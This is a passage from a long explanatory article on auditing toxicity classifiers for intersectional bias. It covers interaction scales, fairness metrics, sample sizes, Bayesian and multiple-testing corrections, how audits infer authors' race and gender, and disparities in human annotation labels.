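Multiplicative prediction = 12 × 8 / 5 = 19.2%

By this standard, a rate of 15% is lower than expected. A rate of 22% is higher than expected on both scales, while a rate of 17% is higher than expected on one and lower than expected on the other.

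More data wouldn't resolve the conflict. The multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by the product of the two differences divided by the baseline, here 7 × 3 / 5 = 4.2 points, so the predictions agree only if race or gender makes no difference. The problem is well known in epidemiology, where *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one varies with the other on at least one of the two scales. An auditor who finds that race and gender both affect the FPR can therefore always report some interaction by choosing the scale after seeing the results.

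Many researchers test for an interaction with logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of a false positive are FPR / (1 − FPR), so an FPR of 20% means odds of 0.25. The model is

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × man + b₃ × (Black and man)

where each variable is 1 if the description fits the author and 0 otherwise. The interaction term b₃ is zero when the odds for Black men equal the product of the odds for Black women and white men, divided by the odds for white women. In the example, that happens at an FPR of 18.4%, close to the multiplicative prediction.

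| Scale | Predicted FPR for Black men | If the actual rate is 15% | If it is 17% | If it is 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 15.0% | no interaction | +2 points | +7 points |
| Logistic | 18.4% | b₃ = −0.24 | b₃ = −0.10 | b₃ = +0.22 |
| Multiplicative | 19.2% | 0.78 times the prediction | 0.89 times | 1.15 times |

When errors are rare, odds and rates are nearly equal, so b₃ is in effect a test on the multiplicative scale. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* describes the product term in this way. At higher error rates, odds and rates differ substantially. With rates of 40%, 60% and 70% for the other three groups, the multiplicative prediction for Black men is 105%, which is impossible, while the additive prediction is 90% and the logistic one is 84%. A b₃ of zero would therefore put the error rate for Black men below the additive prediction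 in this example, but above it with the rates in the table.

Like the ratio measures, the multiplicative scale gives different results for errors and successes. Suppose the classifier does not flag 95% of harmless posts by white women, 92% by white men and 88% by Black women. If the race and gender ratios between these success rates multiply, the predicted rate for Black men is 85.2%, or an FPR of 14.8%. So at an actual FPR of 15%, a researcher using the multiplicative scale finds a large negative interaction in the error rates and almost none in the success rates. On the additive and logistic scales, switching from errors to successes changes only the sign of the interaction.

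Thresholds can create interactions as well. Suppose the toxicity scores of harmless posts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average is 0.30 for white women. Being Black adds 0.05 to an author's average score and being a man adds 0.03, with nothing extra for Black men. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPRs are 2.3% for white women, 4.5% for white men, 6.7% for Black women and 11.5% for Black men, an additive interaction of 2.6 points. At a threshold of 0.3, the interaction is −2.1 points. An interaction in the flags therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything about Black men in particular.

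The additive scale seems the better default for toxicity classifiers because it shows how many posts are affected. An interaction of 7 points means 70 extra wrongful flags for every 1,000 harmless posts by Black men, whatever the baseline. Public health researchers tend to prefer this scale for a similar reason. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* describes it as more relevant for deciding where to intervene, but notes that guidelines suggest reporting both scales. Someone studying the mechanism might choose the logistic scale, since many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds before applying a threshold. But *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a widely used guide to reporting medical research, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, and there is no reason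 to expect classifiers to be different. If an auditor publishes all four rates, readers can calculate the interaction on any scale.

### Fairness metrics mostly measure something else

Common gap measures do not separate interactions from added biases. The interaction is zero in the classifier in the table, but it accounts for the whole 10-point gap in a classifier with an FPR of 15% for Black men and 5% for everyone else. Both classifiers have a worst-case ratio of 5/15 and, for false positives, an ε of ln 3, or about 1.10, because these measures use only the highest and lowest rates.

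Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested this by simulation. They generated five datasets of 10,000 loan decisions. One had no bias, and the others had a bias tied to one attribute, separate biases for race and gender (multiple discrimination), a bias from the combination alone (intersectional discrimination), or all of these together (compounded discrimination). They calculated four measures on the datasets, including versions of the ratio measures and the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues.

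All four measures were near zero on the unbiased data and highest on the compounded data. They were higher for the separate biases than for the interaction alone. Every measure rose steadily when either kind of bias was strengthened, so a high score could come from either. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias than to interaction and may lead auditors to underestimate discrimination that arises only at an intersection.

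Simple arithmetic confirms the finding that the measures mix up the two kinds of bias. The finding that they respond more strongly to additive bias is less secure. The researchers set the strength of the separate biases at 0.85 and 0.90 and that of the interaction at 2.00, and these settings don't obviously represent equal amounts of discrimination. They also drew each dataset only once. In the two classifiers compared above, with groups of equal size, Black men's rate is 5 points above average in the additive case and 7.5 points above it in the pure interaction case, so Kearns and colleagues' measure would be higher for the interaction.

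Kanubala and Valera define intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no overall effect of race or of gender. The forum in the previous section fits this definition because its race and gender gaps were zero and its additive interaction was 32 points. Their simulated data fit less well, because an interaction that affects only one of four groups also moves the averages for the two single-attribute groups that contain it. If only Black men have a raised FPR, the overall FPRs for Black authors and for men are raised too.

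### Measuring the distance from the additive prediction

In *LLM GerryMandering* (November 2026), Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues replace the "worse than each part" test with a direct test against the additive prediction. They audit how language models rate descriptions of people. Each person has several scores instead of a single error rate, which makes the "worse than each part" test even easier to satisfy. In their example, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than men, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression than Hindus. A Muslim woman is then 5 points from a Hindu man (3 across and 4 up on a graph), farther than a Hindu woman or a Muslim man is, even though the two effects have only been added.

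They prove that if two attributes shift the average profile by equal amounts and don't interact, the combined group lies farther from the average than either attribute's group whenever the angle between the shifts is less than 120 degrees. With one outcome, such as the FPR, the condition is that both attributes shift it in the same direction.

Their own measure, the additive residual distance, takes three steps to calculate:

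1. Fit a linear regression to everyone's scores, with a separate coefficient for every value of every attribute and no interaction terms.
2. Subtract each person's predicted scores from the actual ones. The remainders are the residuals.
3. Average the residuals of everyone in the subgroup and take the length of the result.

δ(a, b) = ‖ (1/n) Σ (actual profile − predicted profile) ‖

Here n is the number of people who have both attributes a and b. The figure can't be compared directly with the interaction calculated earlier. With four equally large groups and an FPR of 22% for Black men, the regression predicts 20.25% for them, because it spreads the excess over the estimates for race and gender. The distance is 1.75 points, a quarter of the 7-point interaction.

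A subgroup's distance is never exactly zero in real data, so the researchers estimate how large it could be by chance. They keep each person's predicted scores, flip the signs of the residuals at random and add them back to the predictions. This preserves the separate effects of the attributes but removes any interaction. They do this 2,000 times and compare the real distances with those in the artificial data. The audits they criticise in effect shuffle the identity labels, which removes the separate effects too. A subgroup can then appear to show an interaction merely because race or gender has an effect on its own.

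Rahul and colleagues compared the methods on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 subgroups and no interactions, so every flag was false. The "worse than each part" criterion, tested by shuffling labels, flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset and at least one in every dataset. The new test flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset. When the researchers added interactions of known size, the new test detected 84% of them.

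Most of the false flags came from the shuffling. When the researchers used the better comparison with the old criterion, it produced only 0.03 false flags per dataset, but it detected just 32% of the planted interactions. It missed many interactions that changed a group's profile without moving the group much farther from the average. This matters less for toxicity classifiers because a single error rate can only rise or fall, although effects in opposite directions can still hide an interaction.

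The new test also has limits. The 0.09 figure applies to continuous scores. When the researchers rounded the scores to a few answer categories, as in a real questionnaire, the test raised at least one flag in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. Rounding creates real departures from additivity, much as a toxicity threshold does, and deciding whether to flag a post is the coarsest rounding because it leaves only two categories.

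Rahul and colleagues then audited 13 open language models with 10,000 invented Indian personas who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. The models rated each persona on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. On average, the new test flagged 22 of the 738 subgroups (3.0%) and the old one flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine subgroups were on both lists, so more than half of those the new test flagged were ones the old test had missed. In every model, the strongest interaction was between gender identity and sexual orientation, but the effects were small. A typical model rated a queer transgender persona's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the two labels separately would predict. Only about half of all the flagged subgroups were flagged again in a fresh sample of personas.

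These ratings are of fictional people and don't measure the FPR of any toxicity classifier, but the same method applies to classifiers. A report that a combined group does worse than each of its parts is weak evidence of an interaction if it omits the four rates.

### How many posts an audit needs

Real audits often have too few posts to tell any of these cases apart. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) used automatic classifiers to sort the Davidson corpus by dialect and by the writer's likely gender. They counted 3,157 tweets as both AAE and masculine, but annotators had labelled only 4.7% of these, about 148 tweets, as neutral. They kept 10% of the data for testing their hate speech model, so a test set would contain about 15 of these neutral tweets.

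Even that number may be too high, because the same table lists only 2,716 masculine tweets in total, fewer than the 3,157 that are supposedly both masculine and AAE. If the smaller total is right, at most 1,437 tweets can be both, and the test set would have about seven harmless ones. By the same calculation, a 10% test set would contain only about 18 harmless AAE and masculine tweets from the Founta corpus and about 15 such posts from HateXplain.

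Suppose the classifier flags 3 of the 15 harmless tweets, an FPR of 20%. The usual standard error is

√(FPR × (1 − FPR) / n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 15) = 0.103

or about 10 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval from slightly below 0% to 40%. A negative error rate is impossible, so the simple formula is already breaking down. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 7% to 45%. If the classifier flagged none of the 15, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would still reach 20%. An auditor with these data can't distinguish a classifier that treats Black men well from one that flags a fifth of their harmless posts.

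An interaction is harder to estimate because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. The Davidson test set would hold about 15 harmless masculine AAE tweets, 8 feminine AAE tweets, 98 masculine SAE tweets and 62 feminine SAE tweets. If the true FPRs were 22%, 12%, 8% and 5%, in that order, the standard error of the interaction would be 16 points. A typical audit would report an interaction of 7 points with an interval from about −25 to +39.

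If the groups are the same size, an auditor would need roughly 640 harmless posts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction. Detecting the gap between Black men (22%) and white men (8%) takes only about 100 posts from each. A dataset may therefore be large enough to show that Black men are worse off but far too small to show whether the cause is an interaction or two separate biases.

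Auditors can test on all 148 harmless tweets by splitting the same corpus into ten parts and training ten models, each tested on the part left out of its training. The interval around an FPR of 20% then shrinks to about 6 points on either side, but the result describes an average of ten similar models instead of one. The shortage of harmless tweets mainly affects the FPR estimate. About 3,000 of the AAE and masculine tweets are labeled offensive or hateful, so a 10% test set has about 300 of them, enough for a reasonable estimate of the FNR.

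### Borrowing information from larger groups

In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) use what is known about larger groups to improve the estimates for small ones. In a census dataset they examined, dividing people by gender alone gave a median group size of 14,719. Dividing them by gender, nationality and race gave a median of 172, and the smallest group had five members.

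One of their models is a two-level logistic regression. The first level predicts each group's rate from its separate attributes, on the log-odds scale. The second lets the group's actual rate deviate from that prediction, but assumes that large deviations are rare. The more observations a group has, the more its estimate depends on its own data rather than on the prediction.

For example, suppose the separate effects of race and gender predict an FPR of 18.4% for Black men, and groups typically deviate from such predictions by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. The classifier flags 6 of 15 harmless posts by Black men, or 40%. The data and the prediction get about equal weight, so the combined estimate is 27%. If the classifier had flagged 600 of 1,500 posts, the estimate would be 39.7%.

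The method also produces a range of plausible values, and Foulds and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range. On the census data, with only a tenth of the training set, their Bayesian models predicted test-set outcomes better than the raw group frequencies did. But the more flexible two-level model did no better there than an ordinary Bayesian logistic regression with no interactions.

The model assumes that any interaction is probably small or absent, and with only 15 posts the estimate will largely reflect that assumption. A low estimate for a small group is therefore as much a sign of too little data as of fairness. The assumption also applies to log-odds, so the estimates can show an additive interaction even when there is no deviation on the log-odds scale.

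Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, prefer confidence intervals and focus on who bears the burden of proof. They compare every group with a fixed standard instead of with other groups. An "optimist" calls a classifier fair unless the data show that some group falls short of the standard, and a "pessimist" calls it unfair until the data show that every group meets it. If the standard is an FPR of at most 10% and the classifier again flags 3 of 15 posts, the plausible range is 3% to 37%, using the paper's one-sided multiplier of 1.64. Because that range extends both below and above 10%, the optimist calls the classifier fair and the pessimist calls it unfair. For a small group whose posts a site may be silencing, the pessimist's rule has the advantage that the site can't pass by collecting less data.

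### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests enough groups will find a gap by chance. At the usual 5% level, 80 tests of a perfectly fair classifier produce four false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 98%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 80 tests, an estimate must then be 3.4 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96, and the number of posts needed per group in the earlier calculation rises from 640 to nearly 1,500.

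The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as "Black men" and "young Black men" do. Rahul and colleagues instead take the largest standardised distance from each of their artificial datasets, much as Boxer and colleagues' scan does, and count a subgroup's distance as significant only if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. The artificial data have the same overlaps as the real data, so the threshold is no higher than it needs to be.

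When race and gender each have two values, there is only one interaction to test, so an auditor who specifies that test in advance doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. But an auditor who tries three labels, two kinds of error, several thresholds and both scales, then reports whichever result is significant, has run many tests and should correct for all of them.

### Does an interaction term capture intersectionality?

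Some scholars object to testing for intersectionality with a statistical interaction. Crenshaw wrote about how racism and sexism operate together in law, work and politics, which a regression coefficient does not describe. *Mental health and substance use among women and men* reports that Bowleg, who applies intersectionality to public health, sees it as a framework for analysis rather than a traditional theory with variables to test.

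Kong (2022) argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that computer scientists study the intersection of attributes, such as being Black and being a woman, when intersectionality is about the intersection of oppressions. Her example is an audit of face recognition systems whose error rates were highest for Black women. One explanation is that the training data contained few pictures of Black women. Kong points to the reasons behind this, which include the assumptions of the people who collected the pictures and the shortage of Black women in the companies that used them. Splitting the error rates more finely would not reveal these causes. She adds that auditors must either keep dividing groups into smaller ones without end or stop at an arbitrary point.

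In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) question whether equal error rates would satisfy the people affected. A Black woman whom police profile using face recognition may care more about whether she can contest a mistake than about how often the system makes one. For a Black man whose social media post is wrongly flagged as toxic, the equivalent would be an appeal that a moderator reads.

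The objection is partly right, because the interaction term does not show which group is worse off, and neither do the symmetric measures that Wang and colleagues criticise. If white women had an FPR of 22%, white men 12%, Black women 8% and Black men 5%, the interaction would still be 7 points (5 − 8 − 12 + 22), even though Black men would have the lowest rate. Conversely, a purely additive gap could come from the kind of interlocking institutions that Crenshaw described.

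The main reply is that the statistical question is narrower but still worth asking. Rahul and colleagues offer their additive standard as a working definition of intersectionality, not as a replacement for the theory. They base it on Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which implies a comparison with a sum. Kanubala and Valera add a legal argument. Some institutions, such as Germany's anti-discrimination agency, define intersectional discrimination as discrimination whose grounds can't be separated, and its victims may have no claim under laws that handle one ground at a time. Evidence that the harm doesn't split into a race part and a gender part would help them.

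Kong wants researchers to keep using categories but to examine them in relation to power, and her example shows how the two kinds of work fit together. The face recognition systems misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of Black women. The highest error rates for white women and Black men were 7.1% and 12.0%, and the lowest for white men was 0.0%. Even combining those extremes gives an additive prediction of only 19.1%, so every system had an additive interaction. That result ruled out the explanation that the systems were just somewhat worse for women and somewhat worse for Black people, but left open why Black women were missing from the data. An interaction of zero, however, would not have shown that the systems were fair to Black women.

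## How posts are assigned a race and a gender

The calculations so far treated every author's race and gender as known, but most audits have only the posts. Researchers therefore infer them from the author's words or profile photo, or occasionally ask the author. Every method makes mistakes, which can shrink a real gap in error rates or make a gap appear where none exists.

### Race from dialect

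Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the dialect model that both Kim and colleagues and Maronikolakis and colleagues use as a stand-in for race. They started with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with their location attached. They didn't know any author's race, so they used neighbourhoods:

1. Find the census block group each tweet came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and look up what share of its residents are white, Black, Hispanic and Asian.
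2. Average those shares over all of an author's tweets.
3. Give each of the four groups its own word list, which records how often each word occurs in that group's language. Treat every tweet as a mixture of the four lists that tends to resemble the author's neighbourhood but can depart from it.
4. Go through the tweets repeatedly, reassigning each word to a list at random, with chances proportional to

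P(word | list k) × (n(k) + 10 × s(k))

Here n(k) is the number of other words in the tweet that are currently on list k, and s(k) is group k's share of the author's neighbourhood. Suppose an author tweets from areas that are 40% Black and 50% white, and six of the tweet's other eight words are on the Black-aligned list and two are on the white-aligned list. The bracketed term is then 10 for the Black-aligned list and 7 for the white-aligned list. The remaining word will probably go to the Black-aligned list unless it is at least 1.4 times as common on the white-aligned one.

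A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words assigned to the Black-aligned list, so one author can have both high-scoring and low-scoring tweets. For new tweets without a location, the researchers start from equal shares for the four groups, so only the words affect the score.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure", 30 were at least as common on the Black-aligned list as on the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. The habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent in tweets by authors with high AAE scores as in tweets by white-aligned authors. These checks are good evidence that the model finds AAE, but they don't measure how often the tweets' authors are Black. The researchers call the neighbourhood figures a rough proxy.

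In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) surveyed Twitter users about their race. They trained two classifiers on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had scored, then tested the classifiers on the survey participants. The classifiers identified Black users with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.80, using up to 3,200 tweets per person. Auditors of toxicity classifiers usually have to judge race from a single tweet, which must be harder.

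Filtering a corpus for English can also remove a disproportionate share of AAE posts before an audit begins. The language identification tool langid.py classified 13.2% of tweets by AAE-aligned authors as not English, compared with 7.6% for white-aligned authors. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the tweets that langid.py and Twitter's own tool had classified as not English, and found only three that were clearly in another language.

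### Gender from text

Kim and colleagues trained their gender classifier on a public Twitter dataset with gender labels. They reduced each word to its stem, counted single words and word pairs, and fitted a lasso regression, which drops terms that add little to the prediction. On test data, the classifier's accuracy was 69% for the label "male" and 73% for "female".

Maronikolakis and colleagues trained BERT, a neural language model, to classify tweets as masculine or feminine, using tweets by people who had reported their own gender. They accepted a label only if the model's confidence was at least 0.8. Of the tweets then labelled masculine, 78.4% were by men, and of those labelled feminine, 79.5% were by women. This threshold leaves many tweets without a gender label. In one set of 1,995 tweets in African American English, the classifier labelled about 60%.

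These figures are for the data the researchers used to develop the classifiers. Hate speech corpora contain different language, and one result suggests that gender is harder to guess there. In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to predict authors' gender from the words of English tweets in a hate speech corpus. A simple classifier was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been errors in the gender labels, which came from profile photos.

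### Race and gender from profile photos

Face++ is a commercial service that estimates the age, gender and race of a face in a picture. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools*, Jung, An and colleagues (2018) found that it identified race correctly in 93% of 100 celebrity photos, though it could only label faces as white, Black or Asian. It identified gender correctly in all the celebrity photos and in about 93% of 373 Twitter profile photos.

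Both tests were easy because the celebrity photos were clear headshots and the Twitter test included only photos on which three crowdworkers agreed about the person's gender. An earlier study by the same group, *Inferring Social Media Users’ Demographics from Profile Pictures* (2017), found identifiable people in only about 30% of some 10,000 Twitter profile pictures. An audit based on photos leaves out users whose pictures don't show an identifiable person, including people who avoid showing their face because they expect abuse.

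Huang and colleagues checked Face++ on their own corpus by asking three crowdworkers to judge each photo for 50 users per language. For English, Face++ agreed with the majority on race for 90% of the users and on gender for 94%. With only 50 users, the 95% intervals are wide, at 79% to 96% for race and 84% to 98% for gender. The crowdworkers saw only the photos, so the check measures agreement between Face++ and human perception, not whether either matches how the users identify.

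### Asking the authors

Self-report avoids these guesses but produces small samples. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar paid participants three dollars per study and collected their tweets, but got only 374 Black users and 3,182 white users. People who share their Twitter handle with researchers may also differ from those who refuse. A cheaper approach is to search profile descriptions for statements of race. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues automated this search in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (2020). The resulting data were noisy but still improved race classifiers when tested against survey answers.

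The survey also shows that other people's judgments of a user's race can be a misleading benchmark. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar tested a classifier trained on users whose race annotators had judged from their profiles and tweets. Its AUC for Black users was 0.95 against the annotators' judgments but 0.80 against the survey participants' own answers. Users whose race is obvious to annotators are probably also easy for a classifier to label.

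### What random errors do to a gap

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 20% of harmless posts by Black men and 8% of those by Black women, a gap of 12 points. Each group writes the same number of posts, and an auditor's gender guesses are right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to what the posts contain. The posts labelled male are then 70% by men and 30% by women, and the reverse is true for the posts labelled female:

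FPR of "men" = 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 8% = 16.4%

FPR of "women" = 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 20% = 11.6%

The auditor sees a gap of 4.8 points instead of 12. In general,

observed gap = true gap × (share of "men" who are men + share of "women" who are women − 1)

If errors were random and the reported accuracies carried over to the audit, the methods above would preserve these parts of the 12-point gap:

| Source of the gender label | Reported accuracy | Observed gap |
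|---|---|---|
| Text, Kim and colleagues | 69% to 73% | 4.6 to 5.5 points |
| Text, Maronikolakis and colleagues | 78.4% and 79.5% (precision) | 6.9 points |
| Photo, Huang and colleagues | 94% | 10.6 points |

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. An auditor needs about six times as many posts to detect a 4.8-point gap as reliably as a 12-point gap.

Labeling errors shrink a measured interaction more than a gap for race or gender alone, because the interaction depends on both labels. If race labels are right 90% of the time and gender labels 70%, the race errors leave 80% of the interaction and the gender errors leave 40% of that, or 32% in all. A true interaction of 7 points is then measured as 2.2, and an auditor needs more than 6,000 harmless posts per group to detect it, instead of the 640 in the earlier example. An audit with noisy labels that finds no interaction is therefore very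 weak evidence that there is none.

Purely random labeling errors can't create or reverse a gap as long as the labels are more accurate than chance. If they were the only problem, a gap found with noisy labels would be an underestimate, and an auditor could report it with some confidence.

### Errors that create a gap

A text-based gender classifier and a toxicity classifier read the same words, so their mistakes can coincide. Suppose Black men and Black women swear equally often, in 20% of their harmless posts. The toxicity classifier flags half of the posts with profanity and 5% of the others, whoever wrote them, so the FPR is 14% for both groups. The gender classifier tends to read profanity as male. It labels 80% of the posts with profanity male but splits the others evenly. For 1,000 harmless posts, the audit finds:

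| | Labelled male | Labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| With profanity | 160 posts, 80 flagged | 40 posts, 20 flagged |
| Without profanity | 400 posts, 20 flagged | 400 posts, 20 flagged |
| Apparent FPR | 17.9% | 9.1% |

The audit reports a gap of almost 9 points between Black men and Black women, although the true gap is zero. More posts would only make the auditor more certain of this false gap. Labeling race by dialect can also produce a false gap, because a word can raise both a tweet's African American English (AAE) score and its toxicity score.

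Using photos avoids this problem because Face++ doesn't process the tweet, but its errors aren't random either. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the face recognition audit that Kong discusses, tested the service in 2017 on photos of 1,270 members of parliament. Face++ was 90% accurate on average, but it got the gender wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.7% of darker-skinned men, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

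With equal numbers of men and women and those error rates, about a quarter of the people Face++ labels as Black men would be Black women. Suppose the toxicity classifier's FPR is 12 points higher for men than for women among both Black and white authors, so there is no additive interaction. The observed gender gap would be 8.8 points among Black authors and 11.2 among white authors. An auditor would report an interaction of −2.4 points, caused entirely by Face++'s gender errors. The service may have improved since 2017, and the photos of politicians weren't Twitter profile pictures, so these numbers only illustrate the kind of distortion to expect.

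### The Multilingual Twitter Corpus

Huang and colleagues made the largest attempt to infer authors' identities from something other than their text. They combined existing hate speech datasets into a corpus of about 106,000 tweets in five languages, each labelled as hate speech or normal. Most are in English (83,077 tweets by 64,067 users). The researchers used Face++ to estimate each author's age, gender and race from the profile photo, and they estimated the country from location information. They did this to avoid the circularity described above, in which a tweet's words determine both the author's group and the classifier's output.

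They trained four classifiers: logistic regression, a convolutional neural network (CNN), a recurrent neural network (RNN) and BERT. For each attribute, they reported Dixon and colleagues' equality differences, which add up each group's distance from the overall rate. With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the sum is the gap between them. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, in the order logistic regression / CNN / RNN / BERT.

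| Language | Race, FPR | Race, FNR | Gender, FPR | Gender, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.6 / 2.9 / 6.3 / 0.9 | 1.9 / 0.7 / 0.8 / 0.3 | 5.6 / 5.6 / 5.5 / 0.9 | 2.3 / 1.8 / 1.3 / 0.7 |
| Italian | not reported | not reported | 2.0 / 9.4 / 7.5 / 5.6 | 14.5 / 6.4 / 8.8 / 4.1 |
| Polish | not reported | not reported | 4.5 / 4.8 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 26.6 / 41.1 / 34.0 / 4.2 |
| Portuguese | 0.5 / 3.3 / 5.4 / 18.6 | 6.8 / 5.6 / 7.4 / 4.5 | 0.7 / 1.3 / 8.3 / 12.5 | 5.2 / 1.8 / 9.9 / 5.5 |
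| Spanish | 3.0 / 5.4 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 7.2 / 1.1 / 4.6 | 6.1 / 10.8 / 3.9 / 1.6 | 13.1 / 3.2 / 3.0 / 2.1 |

The English results are the most reliable. The test set had about 12,500 tweets, so a gap of 5 or 6 points is far too large to be due to chance. If the race labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, the RNN's true gap would be closer to 8 points than to 6.3. BERT's small gaps aren't a success, because its AUC on the English data was 0.58 and it could barely distinguish hate speech from normal tweets. Maronikolakis and colleagues got much better results from BERT on similar data, so something probably went wrong in training.

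The other languages have too little data for firm conclusions. The Portuguese test set had fewer than 300 tweets, about 57 of them hateful. A few prolific authors could explain the Polish gaps of up to 41 points, because all the Polish tweets come from 86 popular accounts.

These gaps are unsigned, so they don't show which group the classifiers treat worse. "Non-white" also combines Black authors with Asian authors and others. A review of 60 algorithmic fairness papers, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found 14 ways of dividing people by race, including white versus non-white. Huang and colleagues didn't report results for combinations of race and gender, although their English test set has enough data to do so. If the groups were equal in size, it would contain almost 2,000 harmless tweets each from white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

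The paper also lists the English words most informative about an author's race. Two spellings of a racial slur, a sexist insult and several swear words appear under white authors. Earlier dialect-based research had linked the slur and the insult to Black authors, and Huang and colleagues present this contrast as evidence that obtaining identity independently of the text is valuable.

The list may have its labels the wrong way round. The researchers ranked the words by mutual information, which measures how strongly a word is associated with group membership but not which group uses it more. With groups of equal size, a word in 3% of white authors' tweets and 1% of other authors' tweets gets the same score as a word with those percentages reversed. Assigning words to groups therefore takes a separate step, which the paper doesn't describe. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, using self-reported race,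 found the opposite pattern for the insult. A word cluster containing its plural was among the clusters most strongly correlated with being Black, even after they controlled for gender, age, education and income.

A swap would explain the conflict, but so might the makeup of the corpus. White authors whose tweets end up in a hate speech corpus may use slurs more than white people in general, and many of the non-white authors aren't Black. Counting how often each group uses each word in the corpus would settle the question. Until someone does, the list is poor evidence against the dialect-based findings. If the race labels are reversed throughout the corpus, the gaps in the table would stay the same, because they are absolute values.

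The gender half of the list places "yoga" and "adorable" under women, and "idiot" and a common swear word under men. It has the same weakness, though these placements are easier to believe. If they are right, a text classifier trained on such tweets would learn to treat insults and swearing as signs of a male author, as in the invented example.

### From masculine AAE to Black men

An audit that combines the dialect model with a text-based gender classifier measures a toxicity classifier's errors on AAE posts with masculine features. This is useful because a toxicity classifier usually receives only the text, so its errors affect anyone who writes this way. But the error rate for Black men could be quite different. Suppose 30% of Black men's harmless posts are in AAE, and the classifier flags 30% of these but only 6% of the rest. The FPR for Black men is then 13.2%, less than half the 30%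 that the dialect-based audit would report.

Black women may also be easier to identify from text than Black men. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained a separate race classifier for each gender on samples of the same size, with 122 Black users in each. The AUC was 0.86 for women and 0.77 for men. Linguists had suggested that men use more AAE, which would make them easier to identify. A text-based audit may therefore miss more Black men than Black women, and the Black men it finds are likely to be those whose language is most distinctive.

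A photo-based audit can support a claim about authors who look Black and male in their profile pictures. It is the better choice for testing whether language explains a gap, because the groups were formed without using the text of the posts. Only self-report supports a claim about people who identify as Black men, and it covers only those willing to take part. The survey wasn't designed for toxicity research, so an auditor who used its participants would still need to have their tweets labelled for toxicity.

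A practical compromise is to ask a sample of the authors in the audit about their race and gender, measure how often the proxy is wrong for each group, and correct the gap for those errors. The error rates have to come from the same kind of posts. If an auditor observes a 4.8-point gap and assumes gender guesses are 70% accurate, the corrected gap is 12 points. If the accuracy on those posts is actually 62%, as the English hate speech tweets suggest it might be, the corrected gap is 20 points.

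## Disparities in the human labels

Human annotators treat posts by different groups differently before a classifier is trained on them. In the two main Twitter corpora, annotators labelled AAE tweets abusive or offensive far more often than other tweets, and in one corpus they also labelled AAE tweets with masculine features hateful unusually often. If those labels are wrong, they distort both the classifier's training and the calculation of its FPR.

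### What the 77% figure compares

Kim and colleagues were the first to study these labels by race and gender together. They removed duplicates from the Founta corpus and sorted the remaining 91,951 tweets by inferred race and gender. They expected annotators to label AAE tweets "abusive" and "hateful" more often than other tweets, and to label tweets resembling Black men's language "hateful" most often of all.

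They tested this in three steps:

1. Calculate the share of each group's tweets that annotators labelled abusive, hateful or normal.
2. Draw 1,000 new samples from the corpus at random, with replacement, and use the spread of the results to put 95% confidence intervals around those shares.
3. Fit logistic regressions for the labels "abusive" and "hateful", with terms for race, gender and their interaction. A second version adds the political party whose supporters' language the tweet resembles, and the interaction of party with race.

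The racial gap in "abusive" labels was far larger than the intervals, and gender made little difference. Black men's tweets were labeled "hateful" at a rate well above those of the other three groups, while the rate for Black women's tweets was only slightly above those for white men's and white women's. Kim and colleagues report that, in their regressions, AAE features raised the likelihood of an "abusive" label by up to 3.7 times and Black male features raised that of a "hateful" label by up to 77%. Controlling for party did not change the pattern.

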